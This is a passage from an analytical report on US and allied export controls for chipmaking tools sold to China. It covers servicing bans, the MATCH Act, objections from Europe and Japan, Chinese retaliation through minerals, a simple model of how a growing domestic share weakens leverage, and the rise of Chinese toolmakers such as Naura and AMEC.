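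The cut-off may also have been less complete than McGuire suggests. SemiAnalysis found that, under the rules at the time, Lam could legally sell an advanced etch chamber made in Malaysia to a Chinese fab and have it serviced there, as long as no US persons took part. It is not clear how many fabs benefited. Even so, four years without normal American support have not stopped advanced production at SMIC or YMTC, so a general collapse within a year is unlikely for etch, deposition and inspection tools. Lithography is less certain, because ASML never left and no Chinese machine is ready to take over.

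Some critics fear that a ban would help China in the long run. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, estimates that China has 350 immersion DUV machines worth more than $25 billion. If ASML stopped supporting them, a Chinese toolmaker could take them apart and, more importantly, collect operating data that even the fabs can't see now. The engineer thinks a Chinese company needs this data more than anything else to build its own machine.

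CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counters that Chinese engineers already learn from foreign sales and servicing. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, likewise argues that continued servicing speeds up China's development of its own lithography tools. The two sides can be reconciled, because Chinese engineers learn routine maintenance by working for ASML, while the company keeps control of the most sensitive data and software. A servicing ban would end that learning but also remove much of ASML's control. It would therefore do the most good where the engineers still have a lot to learn from servicing and could learn little from the machines left behind. Probably few tools meet both conditions.

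A narrower ban could avoid some of this. In March 2024, Alan Estevez, then the head of US export controls, said Washington was asking allies to stop servicing key components. TrendForce interpreted this as excluding parts that Chinese companies could repair themselves. Such a ban would apply nearly as much pressure as a broader one, while letting allied companies keep some revenue and some knowledge of what was happening inside the fabs.

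TrendForce expects fabs to face higher costs, hold more spare parts and expand more slowly, rather than halt immediately. This fits YMTC's experience. Tokyo Electron's tracks are probably the most vulnerable tools outside lithography, because they have little Chinese competition and a broken track also idles the lithography machine beside it. Etch and many deposition tools are less exposed because Chinese replacements exist, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese toolmakers could quickly build enough to replace Tokyo Electron's whole fleet.

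## Export rules and the countries that must agree on them

American export controls bar Lam, Applied Materials and KLA from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but Tokyo Electron is still allowed to. The controls apply directly to American companies, but to Japanese machines only through certain legal routes. The US government has so far chosen not to use the strongest of these routes against Japan or the Netherlands.

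### Five kinds of control

The simplest control depends on the item. BIS keeps a coded list of products and puts most advanced chipmaking tools under 3B001. If a tool's specifications match an entry controlled for China, the exporter needs a licence to ship it there, whoever the buyer is. BIS can still approve the sale. It judges some applications case by case and starts others from a "presumption of denial", so most of those fail.

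An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. An exporter needs a licence to send anything that US export regulations cover, even an ordinary pump, if it knows that the item will help make advanced chips in China. Ignoring obvious signs counts as knowing. A Chinese fab working at 28 nm falls outside the advanced category, so it can buy many American tools that a 7 nm fab can't.

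The Entity List identifies restricted customers by name, so exporters do not have to guess what a customer is doing. But a listed customer can try to buy through an alias, as the military university did with Cadence, or through a subsidiary that is not on the list.

The rule on US persons, which took American engineers out of YMTC, restricts help from Americans even if no American goods or technology are transferred. In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so the rule now mainly restricts American companies and Americans employed by Chinese ones.

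Two rules extend US export controls to foreign-made goods. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign tool falls under US regulations if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, ordinarily 25% for China. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) instead covers goods produced directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was produced that way. BIS used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

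### A Japanese etch tool on its way to China

Suppose Tokyo Electron wants to ship a $5 million etch tool from Japan to a SMIC fab that makes 7 nm chips, and that $600,000 of its value is controlled American parts. The tool then faces these tests:

1. Japan's own list. If the tool's specifications match an entry, Tokyo Electron has to apply to the Japanese trade ministry, which can refuse. If they don't, the company can probably ship without a Japanese licence, because Japan's broader controls on unlisted goods are aimed at weapons.
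2. American parts. They make up 12% of the tool's value, which is below 25%. BIS has lowered the threshold to zero for some tools, but with exceptions for allied countries.
3. The FDPR. The tool contains chips, and American software or equipment almost certainly helped make them. Since December 2024 that has been enough for BIS to claim control over many foreign tools bound for China. But it exempts shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries.
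4. End use and buyer. SMIC's fab makes advanced chips and SMIC is on the Entity List, so an American tool would need a licence on both grounds. Neither ground applies to this tool, because steps 2 and 3 left it outside American control.
5. People. Tokyo Electron can send Japanese or Chinese engineers to install the tool, and the 2023 exemption covers its American employees.

Japan therefore makes the only binding decision. If the fab ordered a similar tool from Lam's factory in California, Lam would need an American licence and almost certainly wouldn't get one. If Tokyo Electron shipped its tool from Malaysia, which has no exemption, the FDPR could apply after all.

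### How three countries came to restrict tools

The United States acted first and alone in October 2022, when BIS introduced the end-use and US-person controls on chipmaking and added certain deposition tools to its item list. Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell most of the tools their American rivals could not.

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rules don't mention China, but exporters face a simpler procedure for 42 friendly destinations, which don't include China. Dutch controls followed on 1 September, covering the more advanced DUV lithography machines and some tools for atomic layer deposition and epitaxy, which are ASM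 International's specialities. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025.

Chinese fabs therefore had more than nine months to buy tools that the United States already wanted to keep from them. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales kept rising, reaching 50% in 2024. Much of the rise must have come from stockpiling and from new fabs at mature nodes, which all the toolmakers could supply, rather than from American orders moving to Japan. KLA, an American toolmaker, also got 43% of its revenue from China in the year to June 2024.

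In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its largest package of controls on chipmaking tools. It controlled 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and Piotech. It also extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which gave them an incentive to keep similar controls.

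According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration made no substantive update to these controls in more than a year in office. Some reports describe a change in September 2026. V³ News ran the headline *Commerce imposes new semiconductor export controls on China*, and Hart (2026), in *US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software*, described "a quiet expansion" covering design tools. Neither identifies a rule. Morrison Foerster's November briefing covers the history of the controls but mentions no September rule, and there seems to be no official notice of one. The reports are unconfirmed and probably wrong. The official summary of the November 2026 chip rule lists no new control on chipmaking tools.

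### Subsidiaries of listed companies

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to close the gap for subsidiaries. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own 50% or more. If one listed company owned 30% of a fab and another owned 25%, exports to the fab would need the same licences as exports to its owners. The exporter would have to find out who owns the fab, which is hard when ownership runs through several holding companies.

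Applied Materials estimated that the rule would cost it about $600 million, or roughly 2% of its revenue, in its 2026 financial year. That gives some idea of how much equipment was going to unlisted subsidiaries.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the truce with China. Four days before that year ran out, the agency filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension with the truce. An extension of only two months keeps the rule available as a threat. Export-control law lets BIS make such changes without notice or public comment, so the agency could, with little warning,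 either renew the suspension in January or let the rule return.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end the allies' exemption unless they adopted American restrictions themselves. Its sponsors softened it early on. The table compares the 27 March draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from in April, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

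| Provision | March draft | April committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Tools covered whatever their performance | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etch tools, cobalt deposition tools, and etch and deposition tools for vertical connections through silicon | No such list |
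| Chinese firms covered | Any advanced fab; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong; all toolmakers; many of their partners | Any advanced fab; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC sites already under US controls; all toolmakers |

*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the first version alarmed the industry in the United States and abroad because it went beyond aligning the allies and imposed new countrywide restrictions. Some reports still give the allies' deadline as 150 days, including *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), from 5 December. The deadline will depend on which version Congress passes, if any.

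The committee text would ban sales of "key chokepoint" tools to any Chinese-owned fab, whatever it makes. The ban would be much broader for the covered firms, including ordinary American parts and any foreign product with American content. Existing fabs in China that remain foreign-owned, such as Samsung's, would be exempt.

A tool or component counts as a key chokepoint if no country of concern makes it "in high volume" with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Tokyo Electron's tracks would clearly qualify, but dry-stripping tools probably wouldn't, because China ties for the largest share of that market. US agencies would review the list every year and could remove a tool if Chinese suppliers caught up, though much of the equipment already controlled would stay on it regardless. The agencies would also have to consider electrostatic chucks, radio-frequency generators and matching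 networks, many of which Naura and AMEC can still buy from Japan and Europe.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself. It could claim control over any foreign product that contained controlled American parts, or even a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. The etch tool in the earlier example would meet both conditions because it has 12% American parts and contains chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, virtually every advanced chipmaking tool would be covered. BIS would then write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain the penalties.

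If an ally adopted its own controls, the United States could lift the American ones for that country, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules. The bill would also require a licence for servicing at covered fabs, and it defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process.

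ChinaTalk says the bill would make the controls almost impossible for a future president to reverse, but the committee text expires five years after enactment. Until then, a president would find it harder to offer China tools in exchange for something else. ChinaTalk says this could help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that Congress had limited what they could offer.

### The bill's progress

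The committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April 2026, after adopting one further amendment by its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips". His claim is too strong for SMIC and YMTC, which already have many foreign tools, but more reasonable for new advanced fabs.

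Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version of the defence act by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version was still stalled, MeriTalk reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip export bills to the final text, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his committee oversees export controls, but it is unclear from the report whether the group includes the MATCH Act.

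The MATCH Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. IO+ reported that day that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill was too broad and needed to be amended. If Congress can't agree on changes before the end of the year, it will have to take the bill up again in 2027.

### Objections from Europe and Japan

The Dutch government has led the opposition, objecting to Washington deciding what Dutch companies may sell. In June 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters in Washington that he shared the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands but did not want "cooperation by force", according to Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The Netherlands remains willing to work with the United States on chips in general, and has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, as Tom's Hardware's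 *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* reports.

Other European governments, including Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden, took the Dutch side at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the existing European controls had no leaks. He may be right about sales of restricted tools, but the bill's supporters object mainly to tools and services that European rules still allow.

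Europe has money at stake as well as sovereignty. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German, which helps explain the German government's interest. The White House has told the Europeans that the bill is Congress's initiative.

Japan has said much less. Japan and the Netherlands both declined to comment when the bill was new, according to Tom's Hardware, and Japan seems not to have formally protested since. That doesn't mean Japan agrees to the bill, and its position matters more than the Dutch one for etch, deposition and tracks.

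*New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls aligning allied governments in this way "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". There is an awkward precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts this episode, expects a milder reaction now because the United States has been negotiating with both allies for years and because tool sales matter less to them than gas supplies did.

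The United States also has more leverage than it had in 1982. Tokyo Electron and ASML need American parts and software, and they sell to American chipmakers, so open defiance would badly hurt their business. But a government that gives in to pressure can still resist quietly, for example by reading its own rules narrowly or rarely checking what happens at a Chinese fab. BIS would rely on Japanese and Dutch officials for much of that checking.

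### What the toolmakers stand to lose

Tool sales to China remain a large part of every major supplier's business. Lam's figures come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). The rows cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Company | Period | China's share of revenue | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | 30% | $8.5 billion |
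| Lam Research | Quarter to 27 September 2026 | 35% | $2.89 billion |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | 33% | $4.0 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2026 | 27% | |

If Lam kept up its September rate for a year, the three American companies' combined sales to China would be about $24 billion. A complete embargo would put all of those sales at risk. The MATCH Act would affect a smaller share, since the American companies already can't sell to advanced fabs and many tools for mature nodes would stay legal.

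Lam told investors that licensing rules had reduced its revenue from China and could reduce it further. Its quarterly sales to China still grew by about 25% over the year, from $2.3 billion, which was 43% of its total revenue of about $5.3 billion. China's share of revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. The controls have prevented some sales to China, but they have not so far shrunk Lam's business there.

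The company also told investors that the rules expose it to foreign competition. This gives American toolmakers mixed interests in the MATCH Act. They would like Tokyo Electron to face the same limits, especially on servicing. According to ChinaTalk, servicing can bring in up to 25% of a toolmaker's income. They have much less to gain from wider restrictions on everyone.

### Applied Materials' settlement

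Applied Materials has paid the largest penalty so far for breaking the tool controls. After SMIC was added to the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials kept supplying it with ion implanters, the machines that shoot atoms into silicon. It built them partly in Massachusetts and shipped them to its subsidiary in South Korea, which finished the assembly and sent them to SMIC without American licences. BIS held that the machines were still subject to American export controls after the work in Korea. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed.

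The penalty is large compared with the sales in question, but it equals only about 11 days of the company's revenue from China. A fine can discourage other exporters, but this one came more than three years after the shipments ended in 2022, and SMIC presumably still has the machines.

Congress seems to agree that enforcement is too weak. On the day it approved the MATCH Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 to extend the time limit for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, and 44–0 to raise civil penalties. It also voted 43–1 for whistleblower rewards. These bills have far wider support than the MATCH Act, perhaps because they don't require allies to do anything.

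### How China can hit back

China has answered chip controls with restrictions on minerals, sometimes within days. In July 2023, after the Netherlands and Japan had announced their controls but before those took effect, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS published its package, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the truce. Rare earths, the subject of the 2025 deal over design software, give China the most leverage of these minerals because so many factories need them.

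Beijing can also act against individual companies. In May 2023 it told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. China's competition regulator can also hold up mergers between foreign firms, as it did when Applied Materials tried to buy Kokusai.

China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant in October 2025, soon after the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. Carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. The same method would work in a dispute over chipmaking tools.

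Japan may be the most exposed member of the supplier coalition, because its carmakers depend on Chinese minerals and its toolmakers on Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Toyota had privately warned Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals if Japan tightened its chip controls further. Japan might therefore need a guaranteed supply of magnets and metals before it agrees to withhold its tracks or etch tools, and a threat under the FDPR would not provide that.

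## How fast Chinese suppliers are replacing foreign ones

If the supplier coalition withheld a tool, the damage would depend on what Chinese fabs could buy at home. Yole Group estimates that Chinese suppliers received 8% of China's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and it expects 39% in 2030, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). If the share kept rising at that pace after 2030, it would reach one half in 2033 or 2034.

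### World share and domestic share

CSET instead tracks China's share of world sales in each class of tool. It published its first analysis in July 2025 and an update in September 2026. The data come from TechInsights, which asks toolmakers for their revenue and fills the gaps with public information and its own modelling.

Revenue lags behind ability, so the shares are a poor guide to what a particular company can do. The data also leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own factories. They don't record where each sale took place, so the last column of the table uses Yole Group's estimates of how much of the Chinese market Chinese firms have won.

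| Tools | China's world share, 2019 | World share, 2024 | World share, 2025 | Domestic share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing (CMP) | about 1% (estimate) | about 9% (estimate) | 12.6% | over 30% |
| Etch and clean | under 3% | almost 9% | 10.2% | over 30% |
| Deposition | 2% | 7% | 9.8% | over 30% |
| Lithography | near zero | near zero | 0.2% | under 5% |

In polishing tools, China's share rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET. CSET does not give the share for either year, but it was still 1.5% in 2022, so it was probably about 1% in 2019 and 9% in 2024. Nearly all of the growth came from one company, Hwatsing of Tianjin, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. A fab polishes each wafer dozens of times, but the tools are simpler than most others in the fab.

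China's largest gain in 2025 was in ion implanters, where its share rose by 2.8 points after falling over the previous five years. Its share fell in all the main categories of assembly, test and packaging tools.

World share and domestic share differ mainly because Chinese toolmakers sell almost everything at home:

world share = domestic share × China's part of world spending + exports as a part of world sales

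China spent $46.7 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Yole Group, or about 35% of the $135.1 billion world total reported by SEMI. Chinese suppliers' 23.2% share of their home market, with hardly any exports, would give them 8% of the world market. Their world share can rise because China builds more fabs, even if their tools get no better, so the domestic share is the better guide to leverage.

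Deloitte China puts the domestic share much higher, at 35% of a $55.9 billion market. That would give Chinese toolmakers $19.6 billion of sales at home, compared with $10.8 billion based on Yole Group's figures. Company accounts fit the lower number better. Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research (a US-listed company that operates mostly in Shanghai) had combined revenue of roughly $8.6 billion in 2025. Only nine months of figures were available for two of them, so this total assumes their fourth-quarter sales matched the average of the first three quarters. Other Chinese firms would have to sell another $11 billion for Deloitte to be right, which seems too much unless Deloitte defines equipment very broadly.

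Some other published shares can't be shares of spending. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* puts the domestic share of lithography at around 18%. Chinese customers bought roughly $9 billion of machines from ASML in 2025, so 18% of spending would mean about $2 billion in sales by Chinese lithography suppliers. CSET's figure for those suppliers, 0.2% of the world market, is worth only about $60 million. The 18% may be a share of the number of machines, including simple ones for packaging.

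### How leverage decays

A simple model shows how a growing domestic share weakens a threat to withhold tools. Suppose Chinese and foreign tools are imperfect substitutes, and that when foreign tools become 1% more expensive relative to Chinese ones, fabs buy σ% fewer of them relative to Chinese ones. A higher σ means easier substitution. If s is the domestic share before a cut-off, then losing all the foreign tools multiplies the effective cost by

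s^(−1/(σ − 1))

Effective cost is what a fab must spend to get the same result, including the extra machines and wasted wafers that come with worse tools. In this model the effective cost P satisfies P^(1−σ) = C + F, where C depends on the price and quality of Chinese tools and F on those of foreign tools. The Chinese share of spending is s = C/(C + F). After the cut-off only C remains, so P^(1−σ) falls to s times its old value, and P rises by a factor of s^(1/(1−σ)).

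| Domestic share | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The leverage from a cut-off falls fastest when Chinese suppliers first start replacing foreign ones. With σ = 3, Yole Group's figures imply that a complete cut-off would have multiplied the cost of new equipment by 3.5 in 2021 and 2.1 in 2025, and would multiply it by 1.6 in 2030. On these figures, most of the decline between 2021 and 2030 had already happened by 2025.

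The next table applies the formula to individual classes of tool, again with σ = 3. The shares for etch, deposition and tracks come from Lin and colleagues at Bernstein, and the share for metrology comes from Yole Group. Lin and colleagues give the share for tracks as "low single digits", entered here as 3%. The last column multiplies the extra cost by each class's weight in a fab's equipment budget.

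| Tools withheld | Domestic share, 2025 | Cost multiplied by | Part of equipment budget | Increase in total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etch | 31% | 1.8 | 22% | 18% |
| Deposition | 27% | 1.9 | 23% | 21% |
| Metrology and inspection | 12% | 2.9 | 11% | 21% |
| Tracks | 3% | 5.8 | 4% | 19% |

The four increases are surprisingly similar. Losing access to Tokyo Electron's tracks, a small market in which it has a near-monopoly, would cost Chinese fabs about as much as losing all foreign etch tools, a much larger market in which foreign suppliers have a weaker hold. But Japan could withhold tracks without other countries' help.

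One doubtful assumption behind these numbers is that Chinese tools are equally good substitutes across a whole class. Suppose half of deposition spending went on films where Chinese tools had 53% of sales and half on films where they had 1%. The average would still be 27%, but the cost would rise by a factor of 1.4 for the first half and 10 for the second, or 5.7 overall instead of 1.9. Deposition looks rather like this, since Chinese suppliers are established in PVD but barely present in ALD.

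The model also assumes that fabs choose their tools freely. If officials tell a fab to buy Chinese tools, the domestic share rises even though the tools are no better, and the formula then underestimates the damage from a cut-off. The model also assumes that Chinese suppliers can expand without raising prices, but AMEC and Naura would have to more than triple their output of etch tools to replace the foreign ones. The real cost would be much higher in the first few years than the table shows. The cost applies only to new equipment, since the fab keeps its old machines.

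There don't seem to be any published estimates of σ for chip tools. It is probably low in the first year, when a fab would have to redevelop its recipes, and higher after five years. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing years or tools than for predicting costs.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, contains a fuller model. A dominant country threatens to cut off its inputs unless the target does what it asks, and the target gives in if the cut-off would hurt it more than complying. Much like in the formula, the dominant country's power rises disproportionately as its share of supply approaches 100%. A small home industry can therefore greatly reduce a monopolist's power.

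In the economists' model, the target country chooses its domestic share in advance, whereas the simple formula treats that share as given. A country that fears coercion may subsidise its own suppliers while foreign ones are still cheaper, giving up some of the gains from trade for security. If that is right, the countries that supply it lose leverage partly because it expects them to use it.

A buyer also keeps a larger share of its supply when only one country withholds its tools, because it can still buy from the others. American firms make about two-thirds of non-Chinese suppliers' dry etch sales. If Chinese fabs split their foreign purchases in the same way, an American ban alone would leave them with 54% of their current supply and multiply the cost by 1.4, compared with 1.8 for a ban by all foreign suppliers. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist,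 2026) summarises a working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão that reaches a similar conclusion for export controls in general. In their model, coordinated controls reduce the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone.

Trade data show buyers switching in this way. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that the EU, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chipmaking equipment in the months after unilateral American measures. But some of Singapore's increase must have come from American companies. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have all expanded in Singapore or Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware reports that they booked about $19 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2025, while direct shipments of tools from the United States to China fell to roughly $2 billion.

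### What drives replacement

China's government set out to replace foreign chip tools long before the United States restricted them. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, Gregory Allen of CSIS cites a 2006 national science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. He also cites a 2015 technical roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" programme, which set targets for tools. Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes by 2025. They were also to make an immersion DUV lithography machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030.

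The state has backed these targets with large sums, mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which bought a stake in AMEC in 2015. The fund's second phase made many of the investments in toolmakers. The third has more than $47 billion for the chip industry as a whole, and Chinese analysts expect equipment to remain a priority, according to CSET. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone, more than its 2020 revenue. American Affairs (2026) judges that toolmaking had become Beijing's top industrial priority by 2026.

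Since at least late 2025, officials have also required companies seeking a permit to build or expand a fab to show that Chinese suppliers will provide at least half of the equipment, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Decoder. The government has not published this rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions when tools are scarce and for advanced lines that need tools no Chinese company makes. One source said the eventual aim was 100% Chinese equipment.

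With those exceptions, the rule mostly forces fabs to give up foreign tools that they could still legally buy. It also changes what fabs buy much faster than it changes what they have installed. If Chinese tools make up 10% of a company's equipment and the company expands by 15% a year using half Chinese tools, Chinese tools will make up only 30% of its equipment after five years. Fabs will therefore need foreign parts and servicing long after they stop needing foreign suppliers for new machines.

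Since 2022, Chinese fabs have let local toolmakers test more of their unfinished tools on production lines, but apparently not enough. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) still calls the lack of a close feedback loop between toolmakers and fabs the critical barrier at advanced nodes. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's founder and AMEC's chief executive appeared together on state television to urge fabs to try Chinese tools on production lines. Their appeal suggests that fabs are not yet doing so eagerly.

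The purchasing rule seems to help Chinese suppliers. Naura was testing etch tools on SMIC's 7 nm line soon after successfully introducing them at 14 nm, according to the Reuters story carried by GDN Online. One source said the rule had forced Naura to improve quickly.

YMTC, the NAND maker that lost its American service engineers in 2022, has gone further than most Chinese chipmakers in replacing foreign suppliers. It began removing American suppliers from its production in 2019, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on the project full time, and formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Chinese suppliers already account for more than 50% of the equipment at its third fab in Wuhan. YMTC had an easier task than SMIC because NAND flash depends little on lithography.

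Chinese suppliers have begun to make progress even in lithography. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion DUV machines, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7%. Engineers quoted in China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) expect fabs to take years to bring such machines into production without losing yield.

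### Naura, AMEC and their many rivals

China's toolmakers are growing quickly but earning less on each sale. The revenue and margins below come from company filings.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Change in margin from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | January–September 2025 | 27.14 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) | 41.4% | −2.8 points |
| AMEC | 2025 | 12.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) | 39.2% | −1.9 points |
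| ACM Research | 2025 | $901 million | 44.4% | −5.7 points |

If Naura kept up the same rate in the last quarter, it sold about six times as much in 2025 as in 2020, or 43% growth a year. Industry sources told Allen that about 18% of its revenue came from equipment for solar cells and batteries rather than chip tools. AMEC grew by 37% in 2025.

China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a Japanese ranking in which Naura rose from eighth among the world's chip toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron. The ranking either leaves out KLA or is wrong, because KLA's revenue was more than twice Naura's. Sixth place is plausible and would still be a remarkable rise.

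Margins are falling because Chinese toolmakers are competing with one another as well as with foreigners. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of a trade association for Chinese equipment makers, said in November 2026 that dozens of companies were developing tools for every process, with little difference between their products. He counted around 10 developers of lithography machines and said other areas often had 10 or 20 competitors. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) quotes him on the resulting price wars.

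Overcrowding among toolmakers probably slows progress on the hardest tools. Ten small companies with the same basic product repeat each other's research, and each has only a few fabs to learn from. But low prices help fabs and make it harder for foreign suppliers to keep selling simpler tools. Wang said overcrowding was worst in packaging and testing equipment, while the cost of research had limited the number of competitors in tools for making the chips themselves.

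Chinese toolmakers have begun buying one another. Naura has taken control of the track maker Kingsemi, and AMEC has bought a controlling stake in Hangzhou Sizone, which makes polishing tools. Wang expects this consolidation to take three to five years and thinks the top three firms in each category could move well ahead of the rest. Sales of Kingsemi's tracks may benefit most, because Naura already sells to nearly every large Chinese fab and can offer tracks alongside its other tools.

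Chinese toolmakers have had much less success abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large Korean memory makers, use some Chinese tools but are gradually replacing them with Korean, American and other ones in case the United States tightens its controls, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*. As with TSMC's 2 nm lines, this is little evidence of how good the tools are, but it cuts Chinese suppliers off from some of the customers they could learn most from.

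Korea has two of the world's most advanced memory makers, yet it buys only around 20% of its chipmaking equipment from Korean suppliers, Financial News reports. China's domestic share is already higher, even by Yole Group's cautious count. A country that can buy the best foreign tools has little reason to make every kind itself, so Korea's figure suggests that normal commerce would not have raised China's share much above that level.

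### Did export controls speed up replacement?

In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* attributed the finding in its title to a report. The evidence is Morgan Stanley's analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on a technology for which China depends on other countries, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain.

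The count can't establish what caused the change. A company that lists in 2026 may have started ten years earlier, and Chinese regulators influence which kinds of company can list. Morgan Stanley also had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the controls.

William Reinsch and colleagues argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that the controls push Chinese fabs to design American tools out of their production lines, which costs American companies sales and helps their competitors. Allen replied that China would have tried to replace foreign tools anyway. Besides the targets of 2006 and 2015, he points to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to dominate without any American controls. He also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though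 a little more slowly after 2021.

Comparing types of tool also supports Allen's view. How hard a tool is to make predicts Chinese firms' progress much better than how hard it is to import. The firms have gained least in lithography, where controls are oldest and tightest, and most in polishing, which Japan left off its 2023 control list. If controls were the main cause, they should have gained most where the controls were strictest.

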